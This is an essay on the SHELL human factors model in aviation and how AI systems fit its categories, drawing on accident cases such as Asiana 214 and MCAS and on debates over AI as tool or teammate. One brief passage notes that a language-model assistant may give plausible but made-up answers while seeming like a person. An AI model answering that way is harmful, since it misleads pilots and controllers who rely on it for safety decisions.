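# Classifying AI systems in human factors models of people and machines

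## What the SHELL model sorts and how analysts use it

Human factors is the applied study of how people at work use machines, follow procedures, cope with their surroundings and deal with one another, and of how designers and managers can make all of this suit them. Many writers use "ergonomics" for the same field. Both world wars advanced it, the First through factory production and the Second through military equipment that exceeded its operators' abilities. In *Human Factors in Flight*, Hawkins (1987) describes a wartime research simulator, the Cambridge Cockpit, from which psychologists concluded that skilled flying depends to a considerable extent on the layout of displays and controls. Designers had until then expected people to adapt to machines, but this finding meant that machines had to be designed to suit their users.

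Human factors analysts commonly describe a working system as a set of parts and then look for poor fits between them. The SHELL model, a well-known example in aviation, sorts the parts into software, hardware, environment and liveware (people). An AI system that interprets a situation and chooses an action does not fit easily into any of these four categories, and understanding why requires a fairly exact definition of each.

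Splitting a system into parts gives accident investigators places to look for causes other than the pilot. For decades safety bodies have attributed about three in four aircraft accidents to human performance, a proportion that Hawkins traces to a calculation of 1940. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's civil aviation agency, objected to the label "pilot error" in its Circular 216, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority reprinted as *Fundamental Human Factors Concepts* (2002). The label identifies where a system broke down but not why. A badly laid out checklist, thin training or a confusing dial can each lead a pilot into error. Some of the three in four may even come from the way investigators work. ICAO's *Investigation of Human Factors in Accidents and Incidents* (1993) cites the safety professor George Parker's "Law of Exception", by which investigators who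 have ruled out everything except the pilot conclude that the pilot must be the cause.

### From Edwards's concept to Hawkins's blocks

Elwyn Edwards proposed the SHEL concept in 1972, in a paper for a technical symposium of the British Air Line Pilots Association, and named it after the initials of its four components. Captain Frank Hawkins later redrew it as building blocks. A central square stands for a person, and the four squares that form a cross around it stand for software, hardware, environment and other people. The model's term for people is "liveware", so the block for other people adds a second L. ICAO used "SHEL" through the 1990s and had changed to "SHELL" by its *Safety Management Manual* (2018). The Australian regulator's guide for pilots, CASA's *Safety Behaviours* (2021), uses "SHEL(L)".

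Writers disagree about when Hawkins did this. Noyes, in *Humans*, gives 1984, and guidance on marine casualty investigation in the Nippon Foundation's library gives 1987. The better date is 1975, which ICAO gives in Circular 216, its 1993 investigation guidance and its *Human Factors Training Manual* (1998). Circular 216 was based on Hawkins's own book and Edwards's ideas. That book came out in 1987, and 1984 is probably the date of a publication between 1975 and 1987.

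### The components, and what "software" covers

| Component | What it covers | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Procedures, rules, manuals, symbols | An engine-start checklist; the symbols on an approach chart |
| Hardware | Machines and equipment | A landing gear lever; a pilot's seat |
| Environment | The conditions in which everything else has to work | Cabin temperature; commercial pressure to keep to a schedule |
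| Liveware (centre) | The person whose work the analyst is studying | A captain; an air traffic controller |
| Liveware (outer block) | The other people that person deals with | A first officer; a flight dispatcher |

"Software" is the term most likely to mislead a modern reader. Hawkins used it for the non-physical side of the system, and he illustrated it with a collection of signs from in and around airports. A paper manual is hardware as a physical object, but its wording, layout and index are software, and these usually cause the reader's difficulties.

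In Circular 216, ICAO defines the software block as "procedures, symbology, etc." without mentioning computers. A page later, it lists what a person meets across the liveware-software link: procedures, the layout of manuals and checklists, symbology "and computer programmes". The reprint omits the circular's original date, but the text includes report counts for 1989 and ICAO lists it as already published in 1993, so the model included programs by 1993 at the latest. In 2018 ICAO defined the block as procedures, training and support, and again named computer software only under the link. ICAO has thus treated programs, like manuals, as something people deal with, and has never rewritten the block's definition around them.

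### Links, jagged edges and what the model leaves out

A link, which SHELL texts call an interface, is where the person at the centre meets one of the surrounding blocks. A bad fit between them is a mismatch, and ICAO treats the fit as no less important than the blocks themselves.

When most people speak of human-machine systems, they mean the liveware-hardware link, which includes seats that fit the body, displays that suit the eye, and controls that move as the user expects. The old three-pointer altimeter is the standard example of a poor match. Fitts, Jones and Grether studied how readily pilots misread it in 1947, and Hawkins notes that NASA was still reporting a misreading of 10,000 feet in 1984. Such faults can go undetected for years because people adapt to awkward equipment. As the Civil Aviation Authority reprint points out, adapting hides the deficiency without removing it, and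 the user may never notice it, even when it leads to disaster.

Problems on the liveware-software link are harder to fix because often nothing is broken. For example, a pilot may misinterpret a symbol or a line in a checklist. Early aviation dealt with the liveware-environment link by adapting the person, with helmets, oxygen masks and anti-G suits, and later by adapting the surroundings, with pressurised and soundproofed cabins. This link also covers the visual illusions that mislead pilots on approach, and political and economic pressures, which a human factors specialist cannot change but a manager perhaps can. On the liveware-liveware link, airlines long assumed that proficient individuals would make a proficient crew, until they learned otherwise from breakdowns in teamwork. The link now also covers leadership, communication and relations between staff and management.

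The blocks in Hawkins's drawing have jagged edges, which represent human variability. Levers built to the same specification should behave alike, but people differ from one another, and the same person varies from hour to hour with hunger, fatigue, heat or noise. Airlines reduce this variation through selection, training and standard procedures, and designers have to shape the other blocks around what remains. The model has no scale for how bad a fit must be before it counts as a mismatch, so the analyst has to decide.

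Every link in the SHELL model has a person at one end. ICAO leaves out the links between hardware and hardware, hardware and environment, and software and hardware because it considers them outside human factors. Hawkins's examples of these are, respectively, plugs and connectors, the packaging and insulation of equipment, and certain aspects of equipment instruction manuals. Engineers have other methods for such things. The rule matters for computers because when one machine passes a wrong value to another, an analyst using SHELL picks up the fault only when it reaches a person.

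In an invented example, an airline refits the hydraulic panel in its aircraft and changes a switch label from "PUMP B" to "ELEC 2", but doesn't update the emergency checklist, which still includes the step "turn off pump B". One night a warning light comes on, and the pilot can't find the label, guesses, and shuts down the wrong pump. Calling this "pilot error" would be true but wouldn't explain why the pilot had to guess. The analyst starts with the person at the centre and finds that the pilot is rested, trained and able to read the checklist. The liveware-hardware link also looks sound, because the labels are legible and the switches are well apart. The mismatch is in the liveware-software link, because the pilot can't follow the checklist as written. The analyst also asks whether the engineers told flight operations about the refit (liveware-liveware) and whether darkness or haste made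 the guess more likely (liveware-environment).

Strictly, the fault lies between the checklist and the panel, a software-hardware link that the model leaves out. The analyst still catches it because a pilot had to use the checklist to work the panel. If an automatic system had read the old instruction and shut down the pump with no one in between, the analyst could not have placed the fault in the model until the pilot noticed the result.

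### Who uses SHELL, and for what

Aviation authorities use the model to teach, manage risk and investigate accidents. In its 2018 manual, ICAO presents the model to airlines and national authorities as an aid to safety risk management, the continuous work of identifying, assessing and reducing hazards. ICAO uses it there mostly as an illustration. The manual includes a diagram and a description of each link, but readers have to turn these into questions themselves.

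The 1993 guidance, for which Canada's Transportation Safety Board wrote the first draft, is a working tool by comparison. ICAO gives investigators a set of questions for the individual and for each link, and tries them out on an imaginary accident, assembled from real events, at a place called Anytown. A twin-engine jet with 65 passengers lands at night on a short, wet runway, slides off the end and burns. Nobody is hurt in the overrun. The captain had flown the approach too fast and had not consulted the landing charts for a wet runway, and an investigator could stop there. Going round the links brings up much more:

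- Liveware-hardware: the handles for the ground spoilers, the panels that help to slow the aircraft after touchdown, resemble thrust reverser handles, and the alternate brakes call for abnormal body movements.
- Liveware-software: there are doubts about the training material and about the quick-reference data for landing on contaminated runways.
- Liveware-environment: water stands on the runway, the dark approach invites illusions, and the captain is already badly behind schedule.
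- Liveware-liveware: the company's agent at Anytown never told the dispatcher about the heavy rain, and the dispatcher never briefed the captain on the state of the runway.

Anytown is a teaching case with mismatches planted for the reader to find, so it can show how to gather evidence under the headings but not that investigators who use them find more. To explain an accident, ICAO's guidance pairs the model with James Reason's account of how management decisions and other dormant faults combine with front-line errors. Many investigators classify the errors themselves separately, using a coding scheme called HFACS.

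Marine investigators have adopted the model with little change. Following the guidance in the Nippon Foundation library, they first establish what happened, who was involved and when, then how and why. They treat a mismatch as a possible sign of a safety deficiency in the whole system. The guidance also extends the diagram to systems with several people, machines and sets of procedures. This is closer to a ship's bridge or a cockpit than a diagram of one person in the middle of four squares.

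A rival scheme, the 5M model, has five parts: Man, Machine, Medium (the surroundings), Mission and Management. The first three are interlocking circles, with Mission where all of them overlap and Management around the outside. Both schemes descend from an older triad of man, machine and environment. SHELL adds a block for procedures and symbols and puts one person at the centre. 5M puts procedures and regulations under Management and gives the purpose of the work its own part, which SHELL does not. Because the circles for Machine and Medium also overlap, an analyst can at least mark a problem such as ice on a sensor before any person has met it. 5M gives less detail about the fit between a particular person and a particular procedure or control, which is what SHELL does best.

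### Automation, AI systems and teaming

Automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person could perform, whatever method the machine uses. An autopilot that holds an altitude by a fixed formula is automation, and so is a program that has learned to pick out aircraft in camera images. In 1993, ICAO told investigators using the SHELL model to find out how automation had affected a person's workload, attitudes and mental picture of the task. It put that question under the liveware-software link, although the switches and displays a pilot uses to control and monitor an autopilot are hardware.

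An AI system is a machine system that infers from its inputs what to output, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a passage of text or a command to a control surface, usually using a model learned from data. AI overlaps with automation, but they are not the same. A thermostat automates a task while inferring almost nothing, whereas a system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor infers a great deal but may leave every action to the doctor.

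Machine learning is the usual way of making such a model. A developer chooses a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and supplies examples. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error on those examples, and the developer checks the result on other cases. If an engineer sets the limit for a warning that sounds when an aircraft descends too fast, the engineer can write that limit down and an analyst can look it up afterwards. If the warning instead comes from a model trained on thousands of recorded approaches, the parameters together determine its effective limit, which may differ from one approach to the next and isn't listed in any manual.

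In human-AI teaming, also called human-autonomy teaming, people and an AI system depend on each other to reach a shared goal. An air traffic controller, for example, might work with a program that proposes course changes to keep aircraft apart. The controller relies on the program's calculations, and the program relies on the controller to pass on what the pilots want and to approve or refuse each proposal. "Teaming" describes how the two divide the work, but it doesn't determine whether the program belongs in the liveware block with the controller's human colleagues.

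## Testing whether an AI system fits the software, hardware or people categories

An analyst can test whether an AI system fits a category by identifying what people assume about anything they place in it, then checking whether those assumptions hold for the system. This is more useful than asking directly whether the system is software, hardware or a person. For example, a program that has learned to advise air traffic controllers is software in the computing sense, but that doesn't make it resemble the procedures that SHELL classes as software.

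A checklist belongs in the software block. Its author chose the wording, the pilot can read it, it stays the same until someone amends it, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. A lever is hardware, and it works as specified when someone moves it. People interpret what they see, start things unprompted, learn from experience and talk. AI systems are hard to fit into these categories because they can do some of what people do.

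### Six properties to check

One test is whether the system interprets ambiguous input, meaning input that could support more than one conclusion. A fire checklist lists what to do about an engine fire, but the pilot decides whether there is one. The pilot also has to work out what the height shown on an altimeter means. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describes a prototype cockpit assistant, FOCUS, that does some of this interpretation. It is meant to help a pilot flying alone when something sudden happens, such as a lightning strike. Sensors record breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a trained model infers from these whether the pilot is startled. No single reading is enough to tell, because a fast heartbeat, for example, can have several causes. FOCUS then compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedures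 would direct attention, and highlights the display that the pilot has missed. Kirwan reports in general terms that, in two simulations, FOCUS helped airline pilots regain their grasp of the situation.

The analyst also checks whether the system selects or starts actions, since checklists and levers do neither. Autopilots have done this for decades, so the property distinguishes automation in general, not just AI. A system can also select without acting. COMBI, another prototype that Kirwan describes, finds up to three diversion airports in under a minute, a task that takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes, and the pilots then choose one. COMBI still makes part of the decision, because busy pilots may never look at the airports it left out.

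AI systems differ more sharply from traditional software in that they learn their behaviour. Conventionally programmed automation does exactly what engineers specified, and a specialist can explain all of it even if the code is complex. Aviation certification relies on this. In the standard development process, the V-model, engineers track each step from requirements to tests and run the tests in a set order. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, consider that process unsuitable for AI-based systems, which "cannot be understood as traditional software". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a W-shaped process that runs alongside the V-model and adds steps for managing data and training the model. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge critics who generally accept the W-shaped process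 but say that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically, and others not at all.

That argument is about certifying computer programs, and neither side discusses SHELL, but it also matters to SHELL's software block. An analyst who finds a fault in a checklist expects that someone can find the bad line and rewrite it, but a learned model has no such line to rewrite.

How opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it. An engineer with a week and a set of data logs may work out something that a pilot can't in ten seconds. SHELL puts the operator at the centre, so the analyst should judge opacity by what the operator can follow. A pilot can read a procedure, but Kirwan argues that no amount of theoretical training would enable pilots to follow the calculations of a complex learned system, so designers would have to add a layer of explanation in operational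 language. He expects that even this explanation would only approximate what the system had done.

The analyst should also find out whether the system may change with retraining. An airline that revises a checklist can mark the changed lines for crews, but developers who retrain a model on new data may alter its responses in cases they never meant to change, and they have no list of those changes to send out. Christensen and colleagues want developers to monitor models in service and deploy improved versions, so such changes could become routine. If developers freeze a model before it enters service, retraining won't change the system until somebody replaces that model.

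Finally, the system may converse. A manual can't answer a follow-up question, and an alarm repeats a set phrase. A language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can respond to questions that pilots ask in their own words. Its answer may be plausible but made up, and Kirwan warns that the exchange can feel like dealing with a person, which matters where safety is at stake.

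Adding up the yes answers would be a mistake, because a system that acts on written rules and one that has learned to give advice might both score two out of six, but an analyst would worry about quite different things in each.

### How conventional automation had already strained SHELL

Nothing in SHELL's troubles with computers had to wait for machine learning. Miller and Holley (2018), in *SHELL Revisited*, went round Hawkins's diagram and found computers on all four links:

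- Liveware-hardware: flight control computers and automatic throttles stand between the pilot and the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire controls, which send electrical signals instead of moving cables, can take away the pilot's direct feel for the aircraft.
- Liveware-environment: pilots learn about terrain, other traffic, storms and an approaching stall from warning systems and weather radar.
- Liveware-software: a tablet computer, the electronic flight bag, has replaced the heavy case of manuals and charts.
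- Liveware-liveware: text messages over a data link are beginning to replace radio calls to controllers.

Miller and Holley kept Hawkins's blocks but drew the computers as clouds around the person in the middle instead of putting them in a category. This changes each link, because the person now mostly deals with a computer, which in turn deals with the equipment, the weather or the colleague on the other side. They also point out that the original model treats the links one at a time, whereas a pilot may have to resolve a conflict between a terrain warning (environment) and the map on the tablet (software) at once. They expect this to overload pilots' attention and memory. They rely on existing psychology and surveys and did no experiment of their own, so the revised diagram is better evidence of where the computers are than of how much harm they do.

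They tried the diagram on Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. Five nautical miles out, the aircraft was well above the normal glidepath. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), an account of a talk by two of the investigators, reports that the pilot had set 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier for a possible missed approach and had apparently forgotten.

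The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, then switched to HOLD mode, in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots on the flight deck noticed. Speed fell from the correct 137 knots to about 110. When the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer do so.

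The NTSB listed four things as the probable cause: the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and the late attempt to go around. Miller and Holley took the length of this list as a sign that the Board could not settle on one cause. But in Rosenkrans's account, William Bramble, one of the investigators, said the Board listed four separate deficiencies in the order they occurred so that others could learn from each.

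When Miller and Holley sorted the accident by link, they listed what seems to be the same fault, reliance on automation, under two links. Under liveware-hardware, they wrote that the pilots had become complacent and relied on the computers to land instead of keeping up their manual landings. Under liveware-software, they wrote that the crew had become so reliant on the computers that they watched them instead of the basic landing parameters.

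The NTSB's evidence does give some support to both headings. In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the Board blamed the pilot's wrong understanding of how the autopilot and autothrottle work together, and called for a simpler design as well as better training. The design is a hardware matter. The manuals were also incomplete. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, has a switch on each side of the cockpit. If both switches had been off at the same moment, with the autopilot already disconnected, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed. The investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, note that two of the 777's crew manuals did not mention this. The slides also describe Asiana's policy of using as much automation as possible, which is a procedure and therefore software in SHELL's sense. Equipment,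 documents and policy all contributed to one habit, and SHELL has no rule for whether to record it once, twice or under the person at the centre, so two careful analysts could classify it differently.

Another of Miller and Holley's entries is doubtful. Under liveware-environment, they say the crew ignored the ground proximity warning for too long, but the NTSB's summary mentions no such warning. It describes a row of lights beside the runway that turned from white to red as the aircraft sank below the glidepath.

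### Running the test on four systems

The 777's autothrottle followed rules that engineers had written, and so did two safety systems. *The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and Halawi, 2023) nevertheless calls these safety systems narrow AI, its term for algorithms that do one specific task.

The ground proximity warning system is designed to stop pilots from flying a sound aircraft into the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made it compulsory on large aircraft in the 1970s. A radar altimeter measures the height above the ground directly below, and a computer calculates the trend. If the aircraft goes outside prescribed limits, for example by descending too fast, the system gives the crew one of seven set warnings. The early system could not detect terrain ahead of the aircraft, so it was poor at predicting rising ground. In the 1990s, an enhanced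 version added satellite positioning and a terrain database.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the controls itself. The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up towards a stall. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a MAX, crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which left it vulnerable to erroneous input, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Bellamy (2019) summarises the investigators' report as blaming a combination of factors, including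 a misaligned sensor, gaps in pilots' reporting and training, and weak oversight of certification.

Miller and colleagues write that MCAS required two working sensors. This contradicts the Indonesian finding about the system on the accident aircraft, but it matches the revised MCAS that Boeing fitted afterwards, which Miller and colleagues also describe.

The other two systems in the table have learned their behaviour. One is a prototype neural network (a common type of learned model) that suggests to a tower controller the order in which aircraft should use a runway. The other is a hypothetical language-model assistant that answers a pilot's or controller's questions.

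| Property | Ground proximity warning | MCAS as first built | Learned runway-sequencing aid | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets ambiguous input | No, compares measurements with set limits | No, used the sensor's value as it stood | Yes, within one narrow task | Yes, including loosely worded questions |
| Selects or starts actions | Selects a warning; the pilots act | Yes, moved the stabiliser | Yes, applies its order unless the controller objects | Selects an answer; acts only if connected to other systems |
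| Learned behaviour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opaque to the operator | Little, pilots can learn the limits | Yes, the first training manual left it out | Yes, though it offers explanations on request | Yes, and its explanations may be wrong |
| May change with retraining | No, engineers revise it | No, engineers revised it | Yes | Yes |
| Converses | No, seven set warnings | No | No | Yes |

On this test, the ground proximity warning is ordinary equipment with a procedure attached. MCAS fits the categories less well, for reasons unrelated to learning. It acted without a command from the pilots, and they didn't know about it because the initial training manual had not described it. A better manual would have fixed the second problem. MCAS also did not interpret anything, which was part of the danger, because a high sensor reading could mean either that the nose was too high or that the sensor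 was wrong, and MCAS could not tell which.

Whether to call such systems AI depends on the definition. For the flight deck, Miller and colleagues define AI broadly, as sensors, data, computers and interfaces that emulate human intelligence in certain tasks and so reduce pilots' errors. Computer scientists did call programs made of hand-written rules "AI" long before machine learning became dominant. But a definition this wide would also include the 777's autothrottle and perhaps a thermostat, and an analyst couldn't use it to separate systems with a readable rule from those without one. Kirwan also calls most of today's AI narrow, but says that it typically uses machine learning, and he contrasts it with automation that engineers program step by step.

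The label affects what investigators look for. Investigators who mistook MCAS for a learned system would look for gaps in its training data, but it had no training data. They needed to find its reliance on a single sensor, the missing description of the system, and an assumption about the crew. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

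SHELL is little help with the first of these, because a bad value that passes from a sensor to a computer to a stabiliser involves only machines and so falls outside the model. Miller and colleagues include MCAS in their diagram by labelling the program "software" and its computer "hardware". They use "software" in the computing sense, so the label does not indicate whether MCAS resembles a checklist.

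### Whether the people category fits any better

A language-model assistant, like a first officer, can suggest a course of action, give reasons for it and be wrong while sounding sure. The captain has to judge when to check what either one says. Some of the questions investigators ask about crew communication also apply to machines. On Asiana 214, the pilot flying didn't call out the switch to flight level change mode, and the other pilot, busy with the flaps, missed it. A display showed the autothrottle's own mode change for ten seconds, as Rosenkrans notes, but nobody saw that either. In both cases, an analyst would want to know who needed the information and why it didn't reach them.

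An AI system can't be held accountable the way a person can. Kirwan points out that no court can prosecute an AI system, and that prosecuting its developers would be legally complicated. A pilot who follows an AI system's bad advice and crashes may therefore have to explain to a court why he or she didn't see that it was bad, and a pilot who rejects good advice and crashes will have to explain that too. A captain who takes bad advice from a first officer may face the same questions, but the first officer will face some as well.

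Analysts study human limits as a large part of liveware. The NTSB found that fatigue had probably degraded the Asiana crew's performance, since they were flying when they would normally have been asleep. An AI system doesn't tire, but it has other limits, such as situations unlike those in its training data. It may show no sign of reaching them, whereas a tired colleague yawns or hesitates. Airlines can manage fatigue with rosters and rest rules, but these don't help when a model encounters an unfamiliar kind of weather.

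An AI system also has no stake in the outcome, since it has no licence to lose and won't die in a crash. A stake can be a reason to trust someone, but it can also distort their judgement. The pilot flying on Asiana 214 was a captain in training on the 777. Rosenkrans reports that the pilot was afraid of failing his training flight if the runway lights went from three reds to four, which meant that he was far too low. Investigators can ask a pilot about such fears. With an AI system, they would instead examine what its developers had trained it to achieve and whether that matched what the crew needed at the time.

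A conversational system therefore fits the people category only superficially, in how it interacts with the operator, because it lacks the category's underlying properties. Researchers still dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for such a system, but changing the word would not give it those properties.

### The objection that AI is only more automation

Someone who accepts the table could still make a good case that AI is only more automation and that SHELL needs no special treatment for it, because most of the six properties also appear in older machines. The 777's autothrottle, for example, changed mode without a command to do so, and its logic confused an experienced captain. AOPA, the US pilots' association, reported that Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", a criticism that could also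 apply to people using a neural network.

Learning itself may matter less than it seems. Once developers freeze a model, it is a fixed calculation, in effect a very long rule, and it will usually give the same output for the same input, just as hand-written code does. The person at the centre of SHELL never sees the difference. A pilot who trusts the machine too much stops looking at the airspeed, whether developers wrote its rules or training produced them. Kirwan, who doesn't share this view, traces many of the problems he expects from AI to research on ordinary automation. Bainbridge's work in the 1980s showed that automating a task leaves people with tiring monitoring and rare, difficult interventions, for which they need more training rather than less. If the problems are old, perhaps the old remedies of clearer displays, better training and more manual flying will be enough.

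This is largely right for the operator's side of the link, but it is wrong about what an analyst can do after finding a mismatch. On Asiana 214, the investigators could state the autothrottle's rule in a sentence, check the manuals and find that they left out part of it. The NTSB also found that the designers of the 777's low-airspeed alert had made it for cruise, which explains why alerts like it may fail on approach. Each problem could be addressed by writing the rule down, teaching it or changing it. A frozen neural network also follows a rule, but nobody can read it off the network or print it in a manual in a form that a pilot could use. Investigators would have to run the network on many cases to infer roughly what it does, and developers might have to retrain it and then check that they had not made something else worse.

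Kirwan gives a different reply, based on the division of work. Pilots today train to take over when automation such as an automatic landing fails. Kirwan thinks AI may stop being "just more automation" when a system no longer keeps to a set division of tasks and starts to negotiate, change priorities and take on work on its own initiative. He wrote in April 2025 that civil aviation had no such AI-based system, so his reply is an experienced specialist's forecast. The problem of unreadable rules, however, applies to any learned system, including one that only gives advice.

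The objection holds completely for the ground proximity warning, and for MCAS once someone has described it to the pilots. For the runway-sequencing aid, it holds when the concern is the controller's workload and attention, but not when the controller, or an investigator a month later, wants to know why the program put one aircraft ahead of another.

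## Choosing where to put the AI system in the model

An analyst filling in a SHELL diagram has to put the runway-sequencing aid somewhere, even though it resembles ordinary equipment only for some questions. The analyst can keep the AI system with the hardware and software, draw it on the links, put it beside the people as a team member, give it a component of its own, or stop sorting parts and describe what the people and machines do together. The choice also affects design, because people who call an AI system a tool want designers to build different things from people who call it a teammate.

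### Keeping it with the hardware and software

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is a prominent critic of the idea that machines are teammates. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), he asks designers to start by picturing people who work together, control the technology, and have displays that help them ask better questions. He wants AI to strengthen what people can do rather than replace them. In SHELL's terms, his view places the AI system with the hardware and software and reserves the liveware blocks for people.

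The view is most convincing for a machine such as a surgical robot. In *Human-Centered AI*, a set of keynote slides with the same title as the essay, Shneiderman classes the da Vinci surgical system as a "tele-bot". The slides repeat a statement from the da Vinci website that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the surgery, guiding the instruments from a console. A machine classed as a tool can still do a lot. The Next Web (2022) reported that Shneiderman thinks designers can automate some tasks heavily and still leave people in control of others, as they have with phone cameras and navigation.

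The word "teammate" may also do harm. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports the objection that it encourages designers to copy human abilities instead of using the distinctive abilities of computers. The article also reports the view of Lionel Robert, an information researcher at the University of Michigan, that people who treat human-like robots as peers misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and form wrong beliefs about what they are suitable for. Groom and Nass (2007) went further, arguing that teaming is inherently human, so a machine, like an animal, can assist a team but can't belong to one. *There is No "AI" in Teams* (Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues, 2021), a report from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research, describes their argument and disagrees with it.

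Aviation law already tends to support classifying the AI system as hardware. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a May 2025 paper mostly from NASA, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out that US airworthiness rules for cockpit equipment implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of pilots who are responsible for its safe operation. The rules for large aircraft require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. An analyst who classifies the AI system as hardware can therefore check it against existing rules.

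The analyst can easily miss how much the safety of a "tool" depends on assumptions about people. When engineers assess an aircraft design, they have to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. Boeing, for example, assumed that pilots would react to MCAS within three seconds. Neogi and colleagues say that crews don't always react as designers anticipate, and that the industry has no well-established document on how to validate such expectations. Engineers can often rely on the history of a familiar aircraft, but a new division of work between pilot and machine has no history, so they would need new experiments.

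A tool also has no authority, so with this placement the analyst cannot record what Neogi and colleagues call an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent may carry out an activity while a different agent is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other, which is extra work. The da Vinci comparison avoids this difficulty because the surgeon guides the instruments. It fits the runway-sequencing aid much less well, because that aid goes ahead unless the controller objects.

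### Drawing it on the links

Operators often use an AI system to deal with something else, and the model can show this by placing the system on the link between the two. Miller and Holley's clouds around the pilot are one version of this placement. COMBI, the program that finds diversion airports, is a good candidate for it because the crew works with COMBI's list instead of the airports themselves. For an analyst who draws COMBI on the liveware-environment link, the obvious next step is to compare the list with the weather and runways it is based on.

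Schrills and Franke (2026) give a more general account of such links in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*. They use "coupling" for any method of exchanging signals that lets people and machines process information together. The signals have to travel both ways. In one of their examples, a program in emergency care predicts from health data what resources a patient will need, but the medical staff know that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need more. An analyst of this link would ask whether the staff have any way to tell the program.

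The analyst would also ask who can see the AI system's output, which researchers often leave out. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read in full 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work, and found only 20 that specified this. It matters a good deal in a cockpit, because if only one pilot can see a recommendation, the other can't check it.

The weakness of placing the AI system on a link is that it splits one system into several. A language-model assistant might look up procedures, summarise the weather and draft messages to controllers, and an analyst would have to draw it on three links. If its developers retrain it, all three may change at once, but the diagram doesn't show that they are connected. A link also has no place for the training data or the developers, so the analyst may describe accurately what the pilot received from the assistant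 without finding out why the assistant produced it.

### Treating it as a team member

Researchers who would put AI systems beside the people in a model would do so only for some systems. Carter-Browne and colleagues start from research on human teams, which have a boundary, shared goals, distinct roles, and members who interact and depend on one another. They require at least three members, two of them human, because they think a third member changes how a group works. Under their definition, an AI system that communicates with only one person is that person's assistant or half of a pair. One operator with a swarm of robots isn't a team, and a voice assistant that only responds to commands is a shared resource.

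They also require a machine teammate to have its own view of the team's goals and be able to share it. In their disaster-relief example, a ground vehicle has orders to search one location, but its sensors suggest survivors are more likely to be at another. It should tell the human rescuers about the conflict so that they can change the plan, but never disobey a direct order.

Neogi and colleagues count differently, accepting one person and one machine provided that the two depend on each other for a collective goal and that the work goes better with both or can't happen without both. But the machine must be free to act and decide independently, and able to scan and analyse its surroundings, make decisions based on its assigned goal and learn from what happens. They wrote that this exceeds what current systems can do.

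These definitions can lead to different classifications of the same cockpit. FOCUS, the startle detector for a pilot flying alone, can't be a team member under the ARLIS definition, however capable its developers make it, because it deals with only one person. It might become a team member under NASA's definition.

Carter-Browne and colleagues call Groom and Nass's argument against machine teammates circular, because defining teammates as human already excludes machines. That criticism of the definition is fair, but Groom and Nass also gave reasons, one of which was that people look for human qualities in a machine teammate, don't find them, and then reject it. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that designers can set the right expectations by building machines that present themselves as machines and clearly disclose their limits.

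Groom and Nass's other main reason was trust, which they thought requires both parties to understand that losing it would affect them both. Carter-Browne and colleagues concede that AI systems can't have emotional trust. They argue that an AI system could still estimate how reliable and competent a colleague is, and that it would be vulnerable to that colleague whenever it needed the colleague's input to do its task. This last argument would also apply to an autothrottle, which needs a speed reading to do its task, but nobody would say that an autothrottle trusts the airspeed sensor. Groom and Nass meant something closer to having a stake in the outcome, which AI systems lack.

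Carter-Browne and colleagues attribute to Shneiderman the complaint that AI systems aren't flexible enough. They answer that a teammate needs flexibility only within its own task. This is more persuasive, because a human specialist on a rescue team may also be useless outside a narrow job, and the team still functions.

Classifying the AI system as a team member mainly helps the analyst by prompting questions that wouldn't come up for a simple tool such as a lever. These include whether the system alerts people when an order conflicts with the goal, what information it needs from them, and whether they know it needs that information. The main drawback is that "team member" implies that the machine shares responsibility, which it can't, so the analyst has to note separately which person is responsible for what it does.

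### Experiments on AI teammates

If teaming with AI systems made people perform better, that would be a reason to prefer the team placement, however a team is defined. In early experiments in the 2010s, Nancy Cooke and her colleagues at Arizona State University had a program called a "synthetic teammate" pilot a simulated drone while two people worked as navigator and photographer. This crew satisfies the ARLIS headcount, and the program had a distinct role, though it predated today's language models.

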